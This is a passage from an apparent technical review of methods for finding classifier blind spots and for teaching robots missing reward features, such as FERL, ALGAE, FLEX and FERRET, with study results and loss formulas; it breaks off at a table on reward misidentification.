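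Domino uses a separate neural network to convert each input into a vector. The network also converts text, and it gives a picture and its description similar vectors. Domino then clusters the inputs by their vectors, correct labels and the classifier's predictions, and finds the phrase whose vector best matches each cluster. In tests on 1,235 cases with known groups of errors in photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Domino identified the right group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the group's exact name in 35% of settings.

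A high error rate in the groups such a method returns is poor evidence that the method works. A classifier might be right about 90% of photos of zebras with people, but if a method returns only the other 10%, the classifier will seem to always fail on such photos. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They propose testing methods on synthetic images of simple shapes, where they know every blind spot because they planted it. They also ran a test on real photos, with more lenient criteria. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted blind spots that a method finds, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of its reported groups that match none of them.

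| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, compresses the classifier's internal vectors to two dimensions before clustering. It missed about half of the planted blind spots in photos. Nobody can calculate a false discovery rate for the photos, because the classifiers may also have blind spots that the researchers didn't plant. Discovery rates generally fell when a classifier had several blind spots or when a blind spot was more specific, such as elephants with people. Many failures came from merging separate blind spots into one group.

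These tests provide little evidence about missing features, because Plumb and colleagues created the blind spots by mislabeling every training image in a group, such as all the zebras. A classifier that learns to get zebras wrong and other animals right must tell them apart, so its representation contains the feature that distinguishes them. If the classifier's vectors were the same for two kinds of input, methods that cluster those vectors, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight, couldn't separate them. Domino might be able to, because its vectors come from another network.

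### Using language models to propose groups

Clusters can be hard to interpret, so some recent methods start with a description and check it against the data. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs that locate objects in images. A language model suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves.

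Three experts defined 21 groups of detection errors as a reference, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to these groups and to 21 groups of segmentation errors. GH-ESD proposed 102 groups for detection, which covered 90% of the reference groups. Of the proposed groups, 74% matched a reference group, so about a quarter were false alarms. HiBug2, which searches through combinations of simple tags, proposed 3,666 groups. Of these, 36% matched, and they covered 71% of the reference groups. The same language model that proposed many of the groups also judged whether they matched, which may have inflated the results. The researchers also removed all errors outside the reference groups, so the task was cleaner than a real one.

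False alarms are especially likely when a method tries many descriptions on a small test set. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a check called JANUS, which randomly reassigns each description to examples to show how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. Descriptions with larger differences must then be confirmed on fresh examples.

One analysis tested 34 descriptions on questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered about long documents. For 20 of them, error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points between questions that fit the description and those that didn't. Only one of these differences exceeded the chance threshold, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on fresh questions. None of the 34 descriptions passed the full check.

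A strict check also misses real patterns. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it. JANUS also can't find a pattern that nobody proposed. In simulations with no real patterns, it still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6 to 8.5% of runs, compared with about 1.5% for a standard statistical correction.

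When a test set is small, researchers can generate new tests. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search for recurring patterns of failure, rather than isolated mistakes, within a fixed number of tests. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the idea to agents built on language models. It changes the setting of a task but keeps the condition thought to have caused the failure, then checks whether the agent fails again. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask difficult questions found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109. It also found failures in 11 skills that no alternative method explored.

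Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, used descriptions of errors to write new training examples. People or the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo looked at a small model's confident errors, suggested possible causes, and guessed at related, unseen errors. Retraining on examples written by the language model reduced confident errors by 22.37% on average, at less than a tenth of the cost of using examples written by people, which reduced them by 15.78%. People did better on some tasks they knew well. The small models received the same kind of text as before, so the errors that disappeared were ones that better training data could fix.

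## Choosing questions that expose a missing distinction

When an agent's features leave out a distinction, someone has to point it out, and some questions reveal it much faster than others.

The most useful question compares states that have the same values for the agent's features but differ in other ways. For example, suppose a robot that carries coffee registers only the distance to its goal and the angle of the cup. A researcher could show its owner two scenes in which both values are the same but only one has a laptop in the way, and ask whether the robot should move the same way in both. If the owner says no, the robot is missing a feature. If the cup's angle also differed, the robot could attribute the answer to the angle instead of a missing feature.

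### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two situations with identical features. To illustrate how much matching can help, using invented numbers, suppose the robot's features sort situations into 100 equally likely groups of aliased states, and 10% of the situations in every group have a laptop in the way. A pair exposes the problem if both situations come from the same group and only one has the laptop.

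chance for a matched pair = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

chance for a random pair = 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018

The owner would have to judge about 6 matched pairs on average, compared with about 560 random ones. The real difference could be larger or smaller. Random pairs still provide some evidence, because a low confidence parameter can eventually show that the known features don't explain the answers. With continuous features such as distance, two situations rarely match exactly, so the designer must accept near matches.

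Matching doesn't solve the problem of rare features. If one road scene in a thousand contains an ambulance, it takes about 500 matched pairs on average to find one where only one scene has an ambulance, because in almost all pairs neither does. A single pair is enough if someone deliberately adds an ambulance to one scene, but the agent can't do this by itself.

Standard methods for choosing questions also avoid matched pairs. A robot often picks the comparison whose answer should reveal the most about the weights θ. The Boltzmann model gives two paths with identical features equal probability whatever θ is, so the expected information from comparing them is zero. Merker and colleagues note that this happens whenever two paths agree on the features the person is attending to. A robot following this rule would choose matched pairs last, so a designer would have to reserve some queries for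 them.

If the sensors record the difference, a program can supply the variation by looking for scenes with the same features but different camera images. Otherwise, the oracle has to supply it.

Existing demonstrations may also contain matched pairs. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, PLGA, that searches for them. The robot's representation keeps only the objects that seem relevant to an instruction such as "throw away the can". PLGA looks for two demonstrations that start from the same representation but follow clearly different paths. For example, a person may guide the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill, even though the representation includes neither object. PLGA treats the difference as a sign of an unstated preference, which could be wrong if the person varied their route for no particular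 reason.

### What each kind of question reveals

| What the person provides | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether an action was acceptable | Which part of the action or scene was at fault |
| Demonstration | Good behavior, including details nobody asked about | The reasons for it |
| Correction | When the behavior became unacceptable, and a better direction | Which of several changes the person intended |
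| Comparison | Which of two options is better | Which difference made it better |
| Answer about a feature | Whether a named feature matters, or which values are allowed | Features the agent can't name or show |
| Free description | A feature on nobody's list | Anything the person forgets, and how to compute the feature |

Bobu and Peng say demonstrations are weak because people give them to show how to do a task, not to show what matters in it. Comparisons are easier to give, but as *Masked IRL* (2025) notes, each one carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities.

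People learning a task mostly ask about features. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people videos of four tasks, such as stacking colored circles, and let them ask anything before trying each task. Each person asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were about features, such as whether the grip mattered or whether the top circle had to be green, 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. These learners could see everything on the table, so they could ask about features that a robot might not register.

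In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. Simon asked for labels in the first task, demonstrations in the second and answers about features in the third. Thirteen people ranked the feature questions as the smartest. Ten found labels the easiest to give, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant.

Giving a label took 3 seconds on average, answering a feature question took 7, and giving a demonstration took 24. But Simon had to act out a whole movement before asking for a label. When the time Simon spent asking is included, labels and feature questions both took about 17 seconds, and demonstrations took 31. Simon's questions followed a script. Each type of question also came with a different task, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks.

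Almost everyone answered the label questions with a plain yes or no, which hid useful information. One person said yes but later wrote that the answer applied only to a full box of cereal. The box's fullness may be the kind of feature a robot lacks, but the spoken answer didn't mention it. Some participants explained that they didn't expect Simon to understand anything longer. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes".

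Comparisons have an advantage when a demonstration is physically tiring. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from people who chose between simulated paths with those from a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, at 17.4 versus 24.2, but that difference was not significant.

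### Asking why

A robot can learn more from a comparison by also asking for the reason. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated drives and asked which they preferred, then which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for that preference. This second answer can add as much as 2.8 bits to the single bit from the comparison.

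Ten people answered 20 questions of each kind, with and without the follow-up. The researchers learned a driving style from each set of answers and had the same people compare the styles in 10 new scenes. People chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

The follow-up may also make the comparison more reliable. In a pilot with a few users, the estimated β was 5.65 with feature questions and 1.6 without them. If one drive is better by one unit of reward, people would choose it 99.6% of the time at the first value and 83% at the second. Basu and colleagues think β was higher partly because their algorithm selected drives that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. Such drives are also closer to a matched pair.

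The follow-up question lists seven reasons, all of them features the robot already has. If a passenger prefers one drive because it leaves room for an ambulance, they have to choose another reason or say "I don't know". If they say "I don't know", the method ignores the follow-up and learns only from the comparison. In a simulated example, letting people skip uncertain answers raised the probability the robot gave to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. But if someone clearly prefers one option and skips the follow-up because none of the listed reasons fits, a feature is probably missing. A separate "none of these" answer would distinguish this case from ordinary uncertainty.

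### Counterfactual demonstrations

People can also judge a difference more easily if they see what it does to the robot's behavior. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, consider a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and then crashes into a table when asked for a glass one. The owner might blame the table. Their method produces a *counterfactual demonstration*, which shows how the robot would have acted if something in the scene had been different:

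1. The owner demonstrates how to fetch the glass mug.
2. A program edits the original scene, for example by changing the mug's material or removing an object, and runs the robot's policy on each version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the owner did.
3. The owner sees the failure and the counterfactual success, and says whether the edited property should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with many other values of that property and retrains the robot on the copies.

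The third step needs a person because the right answer depends on what they want. An owner who wants any mug will say the material doesn't matter, but one who thinks of the glass object as a cup will say it does.

The researchers tested this with 20 people on 12 simulated tasks each. In all three test environments, people identified the cause of a failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than without. The gain was largest in the environment with the most possibilities, which had 29 shapes and 81 colors. When the stated goal depended on the property the program had changed, people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. But the researchers gave participants these goals, so the result shows how well people apply a stated goal, not how well they know their own preferences. A program also supplied the demonstrations the owner would normally give.

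The method requires a list of properties to vary and an image editor that can change each one. It tries every possible edit, which would be slow in a cluttered room.

The counterfactual also finds a different problem from a missing feature. If replacing glass with ceramic changes what the robot does, the robot must already distinguish the two in some way, and perhaps it shouldn't. To find a distinction the robot fails to make, we would need an edit that leaves its actions unchanged when the person thinks they should change. Even then, the robot might have the relevant feature but not use it.

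### Features proposed by language models

Both kinds of edit need a list of things worth varying, and a language model can help write one. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn a task description into a mask that hides irrelevant parts of the scene. The resulting representations resembled those people designed and took a fraction of the time to make. But a mask built from an incomplete description can hide something important. For example, "Throw away the can" doesn't mention electronics, so the mask may hide the drill.

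PLGA was designed to repair such omissions. It finds two demonstrations that start from the same representation but differ in behavior, then gives the language model GPT-4 a list of the similarities and differences between the two scenes. GPT-4 suggests preferences that might explain the difference in behavior, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If one explanation is clearly the most probable, the robot adds the relevant objects to its representation. Otherwise, it asks the person.

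In simulation, PLGA tended to outperform a version that used only the task description, but the improvement was significant for only four of nine preferences. A physical robot also learned to avoid a laptop after seeing a person avoid only a drill, so a general explanation can cover objects that no demonstration included. Peng and colleagues traced most of the failures they observed to the program that describes camera images, which sometimes detected an object but couldn't name it. PLGA also considers only the starting scenes, so it can't learn how far from the drill the person wanted to stay.

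*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that shows a language model a person's demonstration next to the path the robot currently rates highest. The model suggests one feature, not yet on the robot's list, that could explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The robot relearns its weights with the new feature and repeats the process if its path is still unsatisfactory.

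The table gives scores for a simulated arm carrying coffee to new goals, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst. In the alternatives, the language model had to produce all the features at once, without seeing a demonstration.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features | Model lists features and sets weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
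| Cup angle | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Asking for everything at once produced many irrelevant features. ALGAE did better on the first three features and about equally well on the fourth, though each result comes from only three runs.

The task was easier than finding a missing feature in a real home. The prompt described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, and it gave positions for only the robot, a person and a laptop. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot's path was good enough, a judgment that a person would have to make in practice. A demonstration usually differs from the robot's path in several ways, so the language model has to choose the most plausible explanation. A matched pair would leave fewer plausible explanations to choose from.

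Language models are best at suggesting what most people care about. ALGAE works only if the model's assumptions match what the user wants. PLGA can ask about unusual preferences. Its explanations were significantly less certain for personal preferences, such as a favorite food, than for common ones, such as avoiding hot objects, so it can often detect when it needs to ask.

Newer methods also use language models to narrow the list of features. *Masked IRL* uses one to mark which parts of the state are relevant and to clarify ambiguous instructions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the language model estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. The more likely this is, the more firmly the robot assumes that the feature's weight is near zero. This is safer than deleting the feature, which is what Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying does, because a person's answers can still override the assumption.

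### Whether people can name what matters

Researchers can't observe a person's true weights, so it is hard to measure how often people correctly name the feature behind a choice. The closest estimate comes from the pilot by Basu and colleagues, who estimated each user's weights and then checked which features the user named. They estimated reliability at 3.8, on the same kind of scale as β, which implies that people name the right feature 88% of the time if it contributes one unit of reward more than each of the other six. If all seven contribute about equally, the rate approaches one in seven. The reliability estimate comes from a few people and depends on the estimated weights being right.

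People do much worse without a pair of options to compare. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, five people tried to select from a list every property that mattered to a task. None did better than chance. Two selected too many properties because they weren't sure how each one would affect the robot. The other three left some out because they didn't imagine how the scene could change. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's color but not its shape, since the target in front of them was already a pan.

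Watching a robot doesn't always draw people's attention to the feature it neglects. In the user study of Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, people who had watched the robot's path reported concentrating only on other features in 9 of 24 cases. This happened once when the robot named the neglected feature.

People find it easier to describe a preference in their own words than to translate it into a list of features. Twelve people in the PLGA study did both, and found describing significantly less frustrating and less effortful. Robots that used the descriptions also succeeded more often than robots that relied on the language model's guesses. But the researchers scored success against the lists participants had chosen by hand, so any features missing from those lists would also be missing from the test.

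### When the question steers the answer

Naming a feature draws attention to it and away from the others. In half of the 24 cases in which the robot named a feature, people reported concentrating on that feature alone, while no one did in the unguided condition. Merker and colleagues also found that the other features varied more from one demonstration to the next, as we would expect if people had stopped attending to them.

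This focus can help when the robot names the right feature. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions*, 12 people compared paths with and without a message that named the neglected feature. The message significantly improved what the robot learned, made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. It didn't significantly change how well people felt they could express what the robot needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature.

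Simulations with one neglected feature showed the weakness that participant had identified. Naming the feature in every question helped at first, but performance later declined. The answers revealed a lot about the named feature but nothing about how to weigh it against the other features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so.

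The risk is greater when the relevant feature isn't on the robot's list. If the robot asks about the laptop and its owner rejects a path because it passes too close to their face, the robot draws a false conclusion about laptops.

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Cakmak and Thomaz found that 81% of the questions people asked were yes/no questions, and that an ending such as "right?" showed that the speaker strongly expected a yes. They suggest that robots could use such phrasing to show confidence, but didn't test whether it makes people more likely to agree. When a feature may be missing, it is safer to show the pair and ask which difference matters before offering a list that includes "none of these".

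## Teaching a new feature to a reward model

A robot that knows it is overlooking the laptop still can't compute the missing feature. It needs a function that measures nearness to the laptop at every point the arm can reach, including points nobody has shown it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes FERL, a method in which a person teaches the robot this function directly and the robot separately learns how much the feature matters. Bobu and colleagues extended FERL in 2022 to robots that start with no features.

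### From a push to a new feature

FERL begins when someone pushes the arm during a task:

1. The robot estimates the confidence parameter β from the push.
2. If β is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses and asks for several feature traces.
3. A small neural network learns the feature from the traces.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero.
5. The robot returns to the original push, uses it to update the weights, and replans its path.

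For a trace about the laptop, the person places the robot's gripper directly above the laptop, where the feature should be highest, and guides the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable. Because the path doesn't have to be a sensible way to do the task, it can provide data about the space above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. The traces should start at different heights and leave in different directions, since repeating the same trace teaches the robot nothing new.

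The zero weight means that the new feature changes nothing until the robot has evidence about its importance. Suppose the feature adds up to 8 along the planned path, which crosses the laptop, and to 3 along the path as bent by the push. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

0 + 0.1 × (3 − 8) = −0.5

The robot now prefers paths that avoid the laptop. FERL updates only one weight per push, the one for the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. Right after teaching, the robot treats the new feature as the one being corrected.

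### How the network learns from traces

The network φ takes the raw input and outputs one number. For any two states, its outputs imply a probability that the first has the higher feature value:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to two states instead of two trajectories. It allows for some mistakes, so a trace can be slightly irregular without spoiling the result.

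Each trace supplies many pairs of states in a known order, because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The *ordering loss* penalizes the network when it disagrees:

L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), summed over all pairs in which s comes before s′ in a trace

If φ(s) is 1 higher than φ(s′), the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it is 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31.

The ordering loss never compares states from different traces. A network could therefore give the space above the laptop's left edge a value of 10 and the space above its right edge a value of 2, as long as both fell along their own traces. FERL assumes that all traces start at the feature's maximum and end at its minimum, and the *start-and-end loss* enforces this:

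L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], summed over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends

Each term is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal. It rises to 1.63 if they differ by 1 and to 3.10 if they differ by 3. The network minimizes L_order + λ · L_equal, where λ sets the weight of L_equal.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. In the 2022 experiments, a trace had 31 states on average. If each of ten traces has exactly that many, the counts are

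ordered pairs: 10 × (31 × 30 / 2) = 4,650

equivalence pairs: 2 × (10 × 9 / 2) = 90

Because there were so few equivalence pairs, training sometimes produced features whose starting values differed widely between traces. The researchers therefore included each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the 90 pairs about as much influence as 4,500 ordinary ones. The 4,650 ordered pairs provide less information than 4,650 independent pairs would, because they all come from 310 states along ten traces.

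Some features have no steady path from maximum to minimum, so the person can say that a trace starts or ends partway, for example at 30% of the feature's range. The network then adds the missing 70% before comparing that start with the others. Finally, FERL rescales each learned feature to a common range so that their weights are comparable.

### Six features on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first acted as the teachers themselves, using an arm with seven joints. They taught it six features:

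- height above the table
- how far the cup tilts from upright
- closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm
- the same closeness when the laptop stands somewhere it never stood in training
- closeness to a person, extending three times as far in front of them as to the side
- closeness to two objects and, to a lesser extent, to the line between them

They recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects, and trained networks on random subsets. To test a network, they compared its output with the true feature at 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace.

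Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. The others generally needed more, and error fell as the number of traces grew. With ten traces, most features closely resembled the true ones, but for the pair of objects, the network learned the general shape but not the detail.

The cause seems to have been too much input. The network received 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, many of which rise and fall together as the arm moves. When Bobu and colleagues gave it only the nine numbers for the positions of the gripper and the two objects, it learned the detail too.

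The same problem arose when the researchers added the gripper's orientation. This raised the input to 36 numbers, and networks trained on all of them learned some features badly. The researchers therefore trained each network on positions alone or orientation alone, whichever suited the feature. This choice makes the main results look easier to achieve than they would be in a home. They also tried automating the choice by training one network of each kind on half of the traces and keeping the one that did better on the other half. This method chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. Another option is to ask the person whether position or orientation matters.

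### Does teaching features separately pay off?

The main alternative in these experiments was *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, or deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. The network has to learn what matters and how much at the same time.

In three tasks, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. FERL received up to 10 traces and some corrections. Deep IRL received the same two features and up to 10 demonstrations, which were about twice as long as the traces. The researchers chose informative demonstrations, some focused on the missing feature and others on the trade-off between features.

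FERL's reward was closer than deep IRL's to the true reward at the 10,000 test states for every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and FERL also produced better paths. More traces steadily improved FERL, but more demonstrations did not consistently improve deep IRL. Deep IRL might catch up with many more demonstrations, but people would have to provide them.

These tests favor FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the robot knew or was learning. If what people want depends on features in a more complicated way, a weighted sum could miss part of what they want even if the robot learned each feature perfectly.

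The researchers also built rewards from scratch, with one, two or three features. For three features, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while deep IRL used 30 demonstrations. FERL's rewards were more accurate overall. But when only height above the table mattered, deep IRL eventually learned a good reward, and its paths were as good as FERL's. Teaching features separately produced better paths only when the robot had to trade off several features.

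### What novices could teach

Twelve people then tried to teach the table, laptop and person features. All had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. Because of the pandemic, they worked in a simulator, where they dragged the arm with a mouse. They watched a video, read a manual and practiced on another feature for about 10 minutes before giving 10 traces for each of the three features.

The features participants taught were much closer to the true ones than untrained networks were (p < 0.0001). Their error was not significantly different from that of features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to produce them with a mouse.

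When the robot lacked a single feature, FERL with a novice's imperfect version of that feature learned a more accurate reward than deep IRL did from expert demonstrations on the physical arm (p < 0.0001). An expert still provided the corrections that set the feature's weight.

FERL lost its advantage when every feature in the reward came from a novice. Across rewards with one, two and three such features, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference between FERL and deep IRL. They point out that deep IRL again had expert data from the physical robot, and they expect FERL to do better when people can move a real arm. But a simpler explanation could also be that errors in every feature fed into the reward here, whereas the robot's other features were exact when only one was missing.

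The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify the missing feature themselves, as they would need to in a real home. The 2021 paper argues that someone who has just pushed the arm presumably knows what they were trying to fix. That is plausible when the concern is a laptop, but participants who watched a robot's path in the study of Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying often misidentified the feature the robot neglected. A person may also care about something as abstract as comfort and not know where to start a trace. Sudden thresholds, such as a line the arm must never cross, are also awkward to teach with a gradual trace.

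The robot could do some of this work. Bobu and colleagues suggest training several networks on the same traces and asking for new traces that start where the networks disagree.

### Learning the reward directly

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) argue that a robot can learn a reward without first having the right features. Their neural network maps the robot's state directly to a reward and learns from whatever feedback a person chooses to give.

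The method relies on the assumption that what a person does is better than slight variations of it. After each demonstration, a program makes smoothly deformed copies of the path and trains the network to score the original higher. A correction should score higher than its own deformed copies and higher than the piece of path it replaced. When the person compares two paths, the chosen one should score higher. The robot trains three networks this way and can ask the person for comparisons on which the networks disagree.

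Mehta and Losey tested this direct method against FERL with 10 simulated people and an arm with six joints. In each of three tasks, the reward depended on reaching a goal and on one other feature (height above the table, distance from a laptop, or the angle of a cup). Every method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received 10 traces for each missing feature, which didn't count toward the total. The table shows which method ended with a path closer to the ideal:

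| Features known at the start | Table task | Laptop task | Cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | FERL | FERL |
| Only distance to the goal | Direct method | Direct method | Direct method |
| None | Direct method | Direct method | Direct method |

So FERL did as well or better when no feature was missing, but it did worse, even with more data, when one was missing, which is the situation it was designed for.

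This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the experiments used different training data. The deep IRL in FERL's experiments learned from demonstrations alone, while the direct method learned mostly from corrections, which respond to the robot's latest mistake. In a separate test by Mehta and Losey, their method did better with corrections alone than with demonstrations alone.

In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues checked the reward at thousands of states across the workspace, whereas Mehta and Losey scored the path the robot finally took. A reward can produce a good path for the task someone has just corrected and still be wrong in places that neither the person nor the robot has visited. Scoring the path may be enough for a robot that will repeat one task, but the wider test is more relevant for a robot that will encounter new layouts.

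The same experiments also tested DemPref, a method that assumes it has every relevant feature. It received one demonstration and 10 comparisons from each of 500 simulated people, who cared about three features. DemPref did better than the direct method when it had all three features, but when one was missing, its paths got worse as it received more comparisons, because it interpreted every answer using only the two features it had.

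Fifteen people also taught a physical arm, giving six inputs each. They rated the direct method a better learner than three alternatives, but all three alternatives learned without predefined features, so the study doesn't compare the direct method with feature teaching. The two approaches could be combined, since the direct method's network can take known features as extra inputs, including a feature learned from traces.

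### Editing the scene instead of moving the robot

Neither approach removes an ambiguity in the feedback itself. When someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from everything next to the laptop, and its posture and the length of its path change. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes letting people change the scene instead. Its method, FERRET, replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable.

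Suppose the gripper is directly above a laptop, and a cup stands 20 cm to one side. The person could give a trace by moving the gripper 40 cm in the direction away from the cup, or by leaving the gripper where it is and moving the laptop 40 cm.

| Distance from the gripper to | At the start | After moving the gripper | After moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| the laptop | 0 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
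| the cup | 20 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm |
| the laptop's original spot | 0 cm | 40 cm | 0 cm |

When the gripper moves, its distances to the laptop, the cup, and one patch of the table all grow, so a network could satisfy the ordering loss perfectly by learning any one of them. When the laptop moves instead, only the distance to the laptop changes. A network that relied on either of the other distances would give every state in the trace the same value, so it could not reproduce the required order.

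Moving the gripper toward the cup would also separate the two objects, but the person would have to realize that the cup could cause confusion. No movement of the gripper separates the laptop from the spot where it stands.

Edits are somewhat ambiguous too. Moving the laptop also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so a flexible network might learn that the person dislikes having the laptop next to the cup. Edits provide little information about how the robot should move, such as its speed or posture, and Ngui and colleagues recommend pushes for teaching those preferences.

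The input to FERRET's *relational model* describes each object by its type, the gripper's position relative to it, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. The same network scores every object, and a formula that approximates the maximum combines the scores. Because the model uses only relative positions, moving a laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the gripper to the right. A *graph model* instead takes the objects' geometry as input and learns the relations, including those between two objects.

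The researchers compared these models with FERL's network in a scene with a cup beside the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. With traces that moved the robot, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood. With traces that moved the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the true feature. The graph models avoided too wide an area, and FERL's network failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

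### When the input lacks the cup's state

Someone may want the robot to avoid the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. FERL's network can't learn this from any number of traces, because its input includes positions and orientations but not whether the cup has a lid. An open cup and a closed one in the same position and orientation produce the same input, so they are aliased states.

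Like the car that can't register an ambulance, the network has to give both cups the same value. If open and closed cups are equally common, the value with the lowest average squared error is halfway between the correct ones, so the robot would treat closed cups as more dangerous than they are and open cups as less dangerous. The network can't learn the difference until someone adds the cup's state to the raw input.

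Ngui and colleagues tested this case with open-cup traces and an equal number of closed-cup "no preference" traces, along which the value should stay constant. As expected, FERL learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models, whose input includes the cup's state, came close to zero error with the closed cup. The researchers suggest that such models may be better than the relational model at learning features that depend on an object's attributes.

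No model was best throughout. The relational model performed best when the scene was edited, while the graph models handled attributes better but tended to avoid more space than necessary. The evidence is also preliminary, because the researchers made all the traces themselves, entered the objects' attributes by hand and ran each test five times. They plan a user study of when people prefer to correct the robot rather than the scene.

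### Describing the feature in words

A condition such as "only with an open cup" is easier to put into words than to demonstrate. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, which replaces traces with typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first judges whether the robot's current features capture the correction. If they don't, it writes code for a new feature, as in ALGAE. It then broadens features that are too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and removes any that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

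Broadening and removing features mattered as much as adding them. In simple grid tasks, ALGAE, which only adds features, scored a perfect 1.00 when the robot lacked a feature but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX scored 1.00 and 0.91 in the same two cases. In a longer test with a simulated arm, the researchers gave five corrections, changing the objects between them. FLEX learned the reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they added features that had only seemed relevant.

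Twelve people then wrote corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unintended consequences. As in the FERL study, the researchers had chosen the preference in advance. Participants saw the robot's path next to the desired one and described the difference.

Like ALGAE, FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so it breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. It also discards information about degree. If someone writes "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX can use the sentence to decide that the laptop matters but not to raise its weight. Traces convey a feature's shape more easily. People in the FERL study could make some traces longer to show that the arm should keep farther from their face than from their side, without giving a number.

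### Checking a taught feature

A trained network's accuracy on unseen data, the usual test, can be badly misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on about 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories. They tested each network on new comparisons and then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

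| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
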